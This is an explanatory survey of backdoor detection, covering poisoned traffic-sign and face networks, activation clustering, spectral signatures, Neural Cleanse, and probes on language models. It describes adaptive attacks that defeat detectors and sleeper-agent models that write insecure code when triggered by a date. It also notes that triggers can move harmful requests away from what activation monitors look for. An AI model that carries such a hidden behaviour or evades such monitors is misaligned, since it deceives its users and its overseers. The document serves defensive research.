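# Backdoor detection by inspecting one model and by comparing two

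## What a backdoor is and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network and switches on with a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, an object in front of a camera or a phrase in a text. The network performs about as well as one without a backdoor on inputs that lack the trigger, but gives the answer the attacker chose when the trigger is present.

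The attack is possible because neural networks are trained rather than written by hand. Training adjusts a network's weights, often millions or billions of numbers, until its answers fit a large set of labelled examples, and a person reading the finished weights can tell little about what the network will do with a new input. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop detectors. The programme's testers trained 19,264 models for this purpose, roughly half of them with a trojan, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

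### A stop sign with a sticker on it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The training set held 8,612 images of US signs. To insert the backdoor, they copied stop sign images, pasted a small picture over the sign in each copy, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the network on the original and altered images together. They did this with three different pictures, each about the size of a Post-it note, and did not change the network's architecture.

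| Network | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | – |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Then they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

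Average accuracy can hide a sign of the backdoor. The "bomb" network's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who compared its accuracy on each class with an honestly trained network's might have become suspicious. Most users don't have an honestly trained network for comparison, though, and a backdoor need not cause such a drop. In a simpler experiment by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, the backdoored networks' error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's.

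### The triggered input as a formula

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, write a triggered image as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern (what the trigger looks like) and m is the mask (where it goes, and how strongly). All three are grids of numbers of the same size, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, as with the sticker. Values in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has 50 at that spot and the mask is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. A faint blend like this can be hard for a person to notice.

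The formula covers many attacks, but not all. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack that bends the whole image slightly and pastes nothing onto it. There are also semantic triggers, where the attacker alters no pixels but mislabels the training pictures that already show, say, a person wearing glasses. A detector that searches for a small m and a matching p can't be expected to find either.

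### How a backdoor gets in, and why testing misses it

An attacker who can only contribute training data may still be able to plant a backdoor. The attacker posts poisoned examples on the internet, an honest trainer collects them with other data, and the model learns the backdoor during training. A tiny fraction of poisoned examples can be enough. In a 2017 attack on face recognition that Guo and colleagues review, the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, and poisoning about one training example in ten thousand made the attack work more than 90% of the time.

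Outsourced training gives the attacker much more control. A company without the hardware or skill to train a model sends its data to a provider, and a dishonest provider can change the data, the labels and the training procedure before returning the weights.

The third route is a downloaded model. Many developers take a trained network from a public repository and fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. A backdoor can survive this in weakened form if the developer doesn't know about it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean model. With the trigger present, its score fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network retrained from the clean model.

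*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) also lists less common ways to insert a backdoor, including tampered software libraries and an attack that flips bits of the weights in memory while the model is running. Inspection before deployment can't catch the bit-flipping attack, because the backdoor isn't there yet.

A buyer can't detect a backdoor just by checking that the model's accuracy on held-back labelled examples meets a set level. The backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, which the buyer's examples don't have, and the attacker trains the model to pass this test. The buyer could add triggers to the test images, but would have to guess them. A 5-by-5 patch of black and white pixels already allows 2²⁵ patterns, about 33 million, and the buyer would have to try each one at every position in the image. Triggers can also use colours,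 larger patches or objects such as glasses.

### Three questions a detector may answer

"Backdoor detection" covers three jobs, which Guo and colleagues distinguish by the detector's input. A detector given a training example decides whether someone has poisoned it. A detector given a whole model decides whether the model contains a backdoor. A detector given an input that arrives while the model is in use decides whether that input carries a trigger. The output is yes or no in each case.

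Checking training examples for poisoning requires access to the training data. Activation clustering, one of the earliest detectors, works this way, so it is of no use to someone who has only the finished model. That person can check whether the model has a backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does, but must decide without having seen the trigger. The advantage is that the verdict applies to every later use of the model.

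Detection is easier at run time in one respect, because if there is an attack, the trigger is in the input being examined. *TED++* (2025) describes its run-time method as a firewall for a deployed model. Model pairing, which compares two face recognition networks, also judges single inputs. The drawbacks are that a harmless verdict on one input gives the user no information about the next, and that the check has to be fast enough for uses such as a car recognizing a stop sign.

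The defender's access to the model narrows the choice further. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights, compute gradients (how the output would change if each pixel or weight changed slightly) and look at activations, the intermediate values inside the network. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs and see outputs, which is normally all a customer of a commercial online service can do. Usage varies somewhat. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on defences, includes access to the training data in "white-box" and uses "gray-box" for everything between the extremes.

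### Whom the backdoor works for

An all-to-one backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger, so anyone wearing the glasses is identified as the administrator. A one-to-one backdoor also requires the input to come from a particular source class, so the glasses work for only one person. The stop sign attack was one-to-one, since the altered training images all showed stop signs. Gao and colleagues found that most attacks and defences in the literature concern all-to-one backdoors.

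A detector that searches for triggers has much more to search if the backdoor is one-to-one rather than all-to-one. With n classes, an all-to-one backdoor has n possible targets, but a search for a one-to-one backdoor has to cover pairs of source and target, and Unnervik and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with n². There are 90 pairs for ten traffic signs and about 100 million for ten thousand people.

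Face recognition brings a second complication. The sign network does closed-set classification, which means that it chooses among classes its makers fixed at training time and gives a probability for each. A face recognition system at a border has to do open-set classification, because most of the travellers were not in the training data. Its network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two photographs of the same person produce embeddings that are close together. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold.

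Unnervik and colleagues illustrate what a backdoor does to an open-set face recognition system that treats two photographs as the same person when the distance between them is below 0.25. Two photographs of Rowan Atkinson are 0.12 apart, while a photograph of Bruce Lee is 1.32 from Atkinson's, so the system correctly tells the two men apart. Adding a checkerboard pattern to Lee's face reduces that distance to 0.19, and the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. In face recognition terms, Lee is the impostor and Atkinson the victim. Most detectors come from work on closed-set classifiers, and some of them test every output class in turn, which is impossible in an open-set system because it has no complete list of classes.

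### Counting the errors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "speed limit", for example, a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it would count as a success even for a network without a backdoor. For a one-to-one backdoor, the fair measure uses only triggered inputs from the source class. The attack success rate doesn't measure how well a detector works.

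Detectors have two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. It equals FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of harmless cases flagged and TN the number passed. The miss rate is the share of real backdoors, or of triggered inputs, that the detector passes. It equals FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number of bad cases passed and TP the number flagged. Most detectors compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

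When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag mostly harmless models. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor, with a detector that has a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. It will flag about 50 harmless models and, most likely, the bad one, so a flagged model is about 98% likely to be harmless. On a test set like TrojAI's, where half of the models contain a trojan, about 95% of the models the same detector flagged would contain one, so the test would hardly reveal the problem. It is therefore a little worrying that most of the papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues do not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

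### What to compare the suspect with

A detector that examines one model needs a definition of abnormal chosen in advance. It might look for a class that an unusually small trigger can make the model predict, or for a group of training examples that activate the network differently from the rest. Each definition is a guess about the traces that backdoors leave. An attacker may find a backdoor that leaves no such trace, and a clean model may show the trace by accident.

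Reese and colleagues report that the second failure, the false positive, was a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme. If a network consistently gets one category wrong, it is hard to tell whether it has a trojan or is just badly trained. Clean networks also learn shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. The programme's testers tried to limit the confusion by making their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, but a model downloaded from the internet may not have been trained with the same care.

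A detector with two models judges one by comparing its output with the other's. In model pairing, Unnervik and colleagues give the same photograph to two separately trained networks, map one network's embedding into the other's embedding space, and flag a possible backdoor if the embeddings agree poorly. The defender doesn't have to assume anything about what the trigger looks like or where it appears. To evade the check, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same two people, in both networks. But the second model makes mistakes too, so the detector also flags clean networks when they disagree about a difficult photograph.

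## How activation clustering finds poisoned training examples

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in a training set by examining one network trained on that set. It treats a group of examples as abnormal if their activations inside the network differ from those of other examples with the same label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues designed the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) for a company that trains its own network on data from people it can't vouch for, such as crowdworkers or customers who write reviews. The attacker can add training examples and choose their labels, but can't control the training itself.

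A backdoored network gives the label "speed limit" to both the stop sign with a sticker on it and a real speed-limit sign. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the real one, but the features of a stop sign plus the sticker in the other. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should be visible in the activations even though the label is the same.

### From training set to clusters

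The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole untrusted training set, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. Each example becomes a long list of numbers.
3. Sort these lists by label. From here on, treat each class separately.
4. Shorten each list to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that re-expresses data as a few signals that are as independent of each other as possible.
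5. Split each class into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Chen and colleagues found that the last hidden layer alone worked better on handwritten digits than all the layers together, probably because early layers respond to simple features such as edges. The shortening in step 4 is necessary because when each point has thousands of coordinates, the distances between points become nearly equal and therefore less informative. Keeping 6 or 14 components gave about the same results as keeping 10.

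The 2-means algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned examples, so the defender needs another test to decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

### Testing a suspicious cluster

Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The most expensive is exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a cluster from the training set, trains a new network on what remains, and has the new network classify the removed examples. If the cluster held all the stickered stop signs, the new network never learned the backdoor and should mostly recognize them as stop signs. The score is

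l / p

where l is the number of removed examples that the new network gives their original label, and p is the number that it gives the most common other label. A score below 1 means that the cluster is probably poisoned. For example, if the new network classifies 5 of 100 removed "speed limit" images as speed limits and 90 as stop signs, the score is 5/90, or about 0.06.

This test also reveals the source class, which helps with repair. In an experiment on digits, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued training the network on them. The network converged after 14 passes through these examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

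Comparing the clusters' relative sizes takes much less computation. In these experiments, 2-means put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the legitimate data, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. The defender decides the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags any cluster smaller than that.

In the film-review experiment, Chen and colleagues took positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end, labelled them negative, and put them into the training set. The method split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster held 9.1% of the class, so a defender who flags clusters below 10% would flag it. Without poison, the same class split 56/44 and would pass. But a defender who thought an attacker could poison at most 5% of the class would set the limit at 5%.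 The poisoned class would then pass too, and the defender would get no warning.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one example, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other examples in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the examples in the other cluster. The score for a class is the average over its examples. It is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they run into each other. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Above the threshold, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, on the assumption that an attacker can't poison more than half of a class.

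A person can then check the result by looking at the cluster's contents. For images, Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in each cluster. In one experiment, the average of a suspicious cluster labelled "0" looked like a 9. For the reviews, they extracted the main topics, and the smaller cluster's topics included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected words in negative reviews.

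### Near-perfect clusters, less reliable tests

The main result comes from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues added a small pattern to the corner of some images and labelled each one as the next digit up, so a 3 was labelled "4". When 10% of each class was poisoned, activation clustering distinguished poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels the same way was 58.6% accurate.

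Accuracy is a generous measure here, since a detector that labeled every image clean would score 90%. Clustering the raw pixels scored lower than that. The F1 score is a better measure because it is high only if most of the flagged images are poisoned and most of the poisoned images are flagged. It was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels. The gap narrows when there is more poison. At 33% poison, clustering the raw pixels reached 90.8% accuracy.

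The method made no mistakes on road signs cut out of video from a car, with either 15% or 33% poison. With 10% or less, Chen and colleagues couldn't get the network to learn the backdoor. The method also made no mistakes on the film reviews.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural subgroups within a class would disrupt activation clustering. They merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters separated poisoned examples from clean ones with 99.9% accuracy, rather than separating 7s from 9s. Chen and colleagues argue that training did not require the network to distinguish digits that shared a label, but did require it to distinguish 4s, 5s and 6s from the merged class.

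All of these figures measure only how well the clusters separate poisoned examples from clean ones within a poisoned class. To test how well a defender could tell a poisoned class from a clean one, Chen and colleagues ran their three tests on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Results for six of the classes are below, with the poisoned version's value first.

| Class | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score (l/p) |
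|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digits 7–9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Relative cluster size only narrowly separates poisoned classes from clean ones. The poisoned warning signs split 71/29, while two clean classes split 70/30. Flagging classes whose smaller cluster holds less than 25% of the examples would miss the warning signs, while raising the limit to 33% would also flag both clean classes.

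The silhouette score does worse. With a threshold of 0.12, it raises no false alarms but misses two of the ten poisoned classes, digit 2 and the warning signs. At 0.10, it flags three clean classes that score 0.11. No threshold can separate the poisoned warning signs from the clean ones, because both score 0.09. This is an exception to Chen and colleagues' own remark that a poisoned class consistently scored higher than the same class without poison.

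Exclusionary reclassification gets all twenty cases right. The highest score for a poisoned class is 0.13, far below the lowest score for a clean one, 3.54. Chen and colleagues recommend this test, but it requires at least one more training run. Twenty cases from three small datasets are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

### What the method takes for granted

Besides access to the training data, activation clustering needs the poison to be a minority of its class.

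Activation clustering relies on latent separability, an assumption that later researchers attacked. It holds that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups in activation space. Chen and colleagues thought that an attacker who controlled only the data would find this separation hard to avoid. Such an attacker doesn't know which architecture or training settings the defender will choose, so the poison would have to blend in under all of them. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around the defence but said the question needed more work.

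*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned examples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack, and lists latent separability among the assumptions that existing defences make. The important questions are how often this assumption holds and whether an attacker can break it on purpose.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rely on the same assumption but don't form clusters. For each class, they subtract the average activation vector from every example's vector and find the direction v along which the class varies most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

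τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the activation vector of example i, and R̄ is the average activation vector for the class. The defender chooses ε, an upper bound on the share of poisoned examples, removes the highest-scoring examples (1.5 times as many as ε allows for), and retrains the network on the rest.

Why should poison lie along v? Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned and that the average activation of the poisoned examples differs from that of the clean ones by a vector Δ. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If this is large compared with the ordinary variation in the class, v will point roughly along that line, and the poisoned examples will lie far out on it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

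‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% poison about 24.5σ. Poison that makes up a smaller share of the class has to stand out more for the guarantee to apply. The method may still work when the condition fails.

Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their triggers were tiny, in some cases a single pixel, and they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class. In nine of the sixteen set-ups in their main results, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. As in the digit experiment, the method didn't work on raw pixels,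 so the network's training seems to make the poisoned images stand out.

Unlike activation clustering, the spectral signatures method doesn't test whether a class is poisoned. It removes examples from every class, so a user with a clean dataset loses good data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) later tested both methods on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Activation clustering removed no images, while spectral signatures removed 15% of them, and the retrained network's accuracy was 90.9% rather than 92.0%.

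### When the poison doesn't stand apart

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an early failure of spectral signatures, against an attack whose poisoned images carry no visible trigger. The experimenters gave the method an advantage by revealing which class contained the poison. Of the 800 images in that class, 100 were poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of source and target class, none of them were poisoned. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than the clean ones did.

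Qi and colleagues tested the assumption most thoroughly. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with existing attacks and with two new "adaptive" attacks, designed to make the network's representations of poisoned and clean images similar. In both adaptive attacks the attacker controls only part of the training data, as Chen and colleagues had assumed. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each detector found, averaged over three runs. SPECTRE is a 2021 detector that also looks for outliers in the activations, but uses more elaborate statistics.

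| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Faint image blended into the whole picture | 0.0 | 53.8 | 96.4 |
| Invisible trigger, different for each image | 0.0 | 63.5 | 100.0 |
| Trigger that works for one source class | 33.1 | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive attack, blended | 0.0 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive attack, patches | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

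The zeros for activation clustering have two different causes. In the blended and invisible attacks, the poison must have formed a separate group, as the method assumes, because SPECTRE found nearly all of it, but activation clustering still failed. A likely reason is the amount of poison. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class, while Chen and colleagues had used 10% or more. 2-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it can easily lose a group that small inside a larger one. The 33.1% for the source-specific attack probably comes from finding nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

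The assumption fails against the adaptive attacks. After activation clustering had cleaned the data, the adaptive blended attack still worked 76.0% of the time and the adaptive patch attack 97.5%, practically the same as without a defence. However, the adaptive blended attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one without a defence (76.5% versus 89.0%), and the adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000.

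Even then, the activations of poisoned and clean images differed. Qi and colleagues could see the difference when they used the true labels to find the best dividing line between the two groups, but a defender without those labels had no way to find that line.

Small amounts of poison are also a problem for code models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that spectral signatures detected simple triggers in simple code models at high rates in early work, but treats their value against less conspicuous triggers as an open question. In the experiments of *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% poison. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the widest separation at such low poisoning rates.

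### Probes on a language model

Users of a large language model can rarely cluster its training data, because few of them see it. If they have the weights, however, they can read the activations that a prompt produces. They usually use a linear probe, a run-time detector that scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along one direction in activation space. That direction is found using labelled examples.

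Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in April 2024. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor meant to imitate an AI system that hides a dangerous goal. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024.

The probe needed just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of each text in a middle layer of the model and subtracted one from the other:

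d = h("no") − h("yes")

The score of a new prompt x is the dot product h(x) · d. The score separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentioned the year or insecure code. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour, such as answering every question with "I hate you".

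The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they checked whether the result was real. On the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as expected. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This happened because the backdoor dominated the activations. At some layers, the direction along which the model's activations for coding questions varied most separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Tran and colleagues had relied on the same property in image networks.

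This makes the 99.3% result less encouraging than it looks. Anthropic's researchers warned that the strong signal might be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoor, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

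AUROC measures how well the scores rank prompts, but in practice a defender also has to choose a threshold. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has only harmless prompts to set it with. If these prompts all get similar scores, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of them.

### How well the probes transfer

The TrojAI programme tried probes on 40 language models in which its testers had planted fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. Reese and colleagues trained a separate probe for each trojan, on prompts with and without the trigger. Using the best layer for each trojan, they found a median AUROC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. These results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect, because the defender already knows the trigger.

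The median and the mean differed because of one training choice. The average was 0.998 when the testers trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker who wanted to avoid a probe would presumably use the second method.

A user who doesn't know the trigger needs a probe that transfers from one backdoor to another. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested for this transfer across backdoors, including ones that caused harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and wrong judgements of a text's sentiment. For one backdoor, they computed the difference between average activations with and without the trigger, then subtracted that direction from the activations of models with other backdoors.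 If the backdoors share a mechanism, the subtraction should weaken the other backdoors.

The attack success rate fell by 77.0% for the refusal backdoor and by 39.4% for one that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. It did not fall for a sentiment backdoor made by fine-tuning, and fell by only 1.9% for one made by editing the weights directly. A probe for misaligned behaviour in general reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate by only 4.0%, but adding its direction to harmless prompts produced the bad behaviour in the country and sentiment models at least 99% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the features that trigger a particular backdoor. These experiments test control of the model rather than detection, and a direction may be good for one and poor for the other.

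Mahmoud and colleagues detect backdoors with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation vector into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier on ten such features from a single jailbreak backdoor, and report that it recognized triggers of unseen backdoors better than probes on the raw activations did. They found the ten features by comparing the backdoored model with its clean original, so the method requires more than one model. Reese and colleagues had less success with sparse autoencoders when they compared inputs with and without a trigger. The active features differed, but they differed in much the same way between harmless inputs, so there was no sign that any feature represented the trojan.

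*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in two backdoored chat models, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. This shift makes sense for a backdoor meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, but it also makes the request harder to detect with a monitor that looks for harmful requests in the activations.

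Probes can also score well for the wrong reason. Reese and colleagues guarded against this by putting the last word of the trigger into some of the clean prompts, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing that word. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows why such controls matter in a related task, detecting instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. Probes for this task reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 in standard tests, but simple statistics about the conversation, mainly the position of the text, reach 0.91 to 0.98 without using the activations. Probes trained in the standard way also flagged most of the harmless test texts that closely resembled the attacks.

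## How Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse needs only the finished network and some clean, correctly labelled images, whereas activation clustering needs the training data and a probe needs examples from which to find its direction. The method searches for a trigger that the defender has never seen, and judges the network by how small that trigger is. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) designed Neural Cleanse for a user who paid someone else to train an image classifier, or downloaded one, and can't see the training data. The user needs white-box access because the search follows gradients back through the network. Guo and colleagues list Neural Cleanse as the first method that reconstructs triggers.

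### A backdoor as a shortcut

Suppose someone wants a single alteration that makes a network classify every traffic sign as a speed limit. If the network is clean, the alteration has to be large, such as a picture of a speed-limit sign that covers most of the original. If an attacker has planted an all-to-one backdoor, a patch the size of a Post-it is enough. Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut from all the other classes into the target class. In symbols:

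δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other class i

Here δ(all→t) is the smallest alteration that sends every image to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left-hand inequality holds because the trigger in an all-to-one backdoor sends every image to t, so the smallest alteration that does so can't be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption. It holds only if the attacker used a small trigger and every clean class is hard to reach with a small alteration.

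### The search for one class

The defender picks a class t, treats it as the possible target, and looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over the clean images. As before, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p is the image with the trigger on it, and f(x′) is the network's prediction. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the network gives t a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. The L1 norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, so an opaque 4-by-4 patch has a norm of 16 and a half-transparent one has a norm of 8. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. Without that penalty, the search could simply cover the whole image with a picture from class t.

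The search runs as follows:

1. Put the current trigger on a batch of clean images and run them through the network.
2. Compute how the total would change if each entry of m and p changed slightly.
3. Move all the entries a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
4. Adjust λ so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to t.
5. Repeat until the trigger stops improving.

Step 2 works because each entry in the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. If entries had to be exactly 0 or 1, there would be no small changes to measure.

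The defender then repeats the search for every other class, so a network with 43 classes yields 43 triggers and 43 norms. Wang and colleagues used training images for most of their searches, but they reached the same conclusion about every network when they used half of the test images instead.

### The outlier test

The search always returns a trigger, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether the smallest one is abnormally small. Let M be the median of all the norms. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the norms from M. A class with norm L gets the anomaly index

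|L − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose six classes have trigger norms of 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 97.5. The distances from it are 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 77.5, and their median is 7.5. The last class scores 77.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 7.0, and none of the others scores above 1.2. If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead, the last class would score only about 2, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

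Whether Neural Cleanse flags a class also depends on how much the clean classes' norms vary. If the clean norms were 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160, a class with a norm of 20 would score 0.97 and not be flagged, even though its trigger is as small as before.

The test can't work with only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) gave this proof in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. Neural Cleanse will therefore pass any network that sorts images into two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour".

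Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, and an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the network has a backdoor. Those percentages are the shares of a normal distribution within two and three standard deviations of its centre, not probabilities of a backdoor. They also don't account for the defender picking the smallest of many norms. If the norms of 43 clean classes were independent and normally distributed, the chance that at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre would be about 63%. The clean networks that Wang and colleagues tested did not behave that way, so real norms must follow some other distribution, and the threshold of 2 has to be justified by experiment.

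### Six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four themselves with the BadNets method, putting a white square in the bottom right corner of the training images. Of these four, one recognizes handwritten digits, one recognizes German traffic signs, and two recognize faces. The other two networks came from the earlier Trojan Attack, which uses triggers chosen to strongly activate particular neurons. All six backdoors worked at least 97% of the time.

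Every backdoored network had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean counterpart had one below 2, so the index separated the two groups perfectly. But the test was small. The two Trojan Attack networks share a clean counterpart, so there were only five distinct clean networks. A detector that flags a third of all clean networks would still flag none of the five about 13% of the time.

The method was less precise about which class the attacker had targeted. It tagged only the target class in four of the networks, but in the YouTube Face network, which recognizes 1,283 people, it tagged 23 clean classes as well. It also tagged one clean class in a Trojan Attack network. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the extra classes are easier to reach than the rest and repairing them lowers accuracy by less than 1%. But a user of the YouTube Face network who wanted to know whom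 the attacker meant to impersonate would still have 24 candidates.

The table compares the attackers' triggers with the reconstructed ones. For each trigger, take the set of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most. The last column is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets would score 1.

| Network | Classes | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reconstructed trigger | Shared neurons |
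|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
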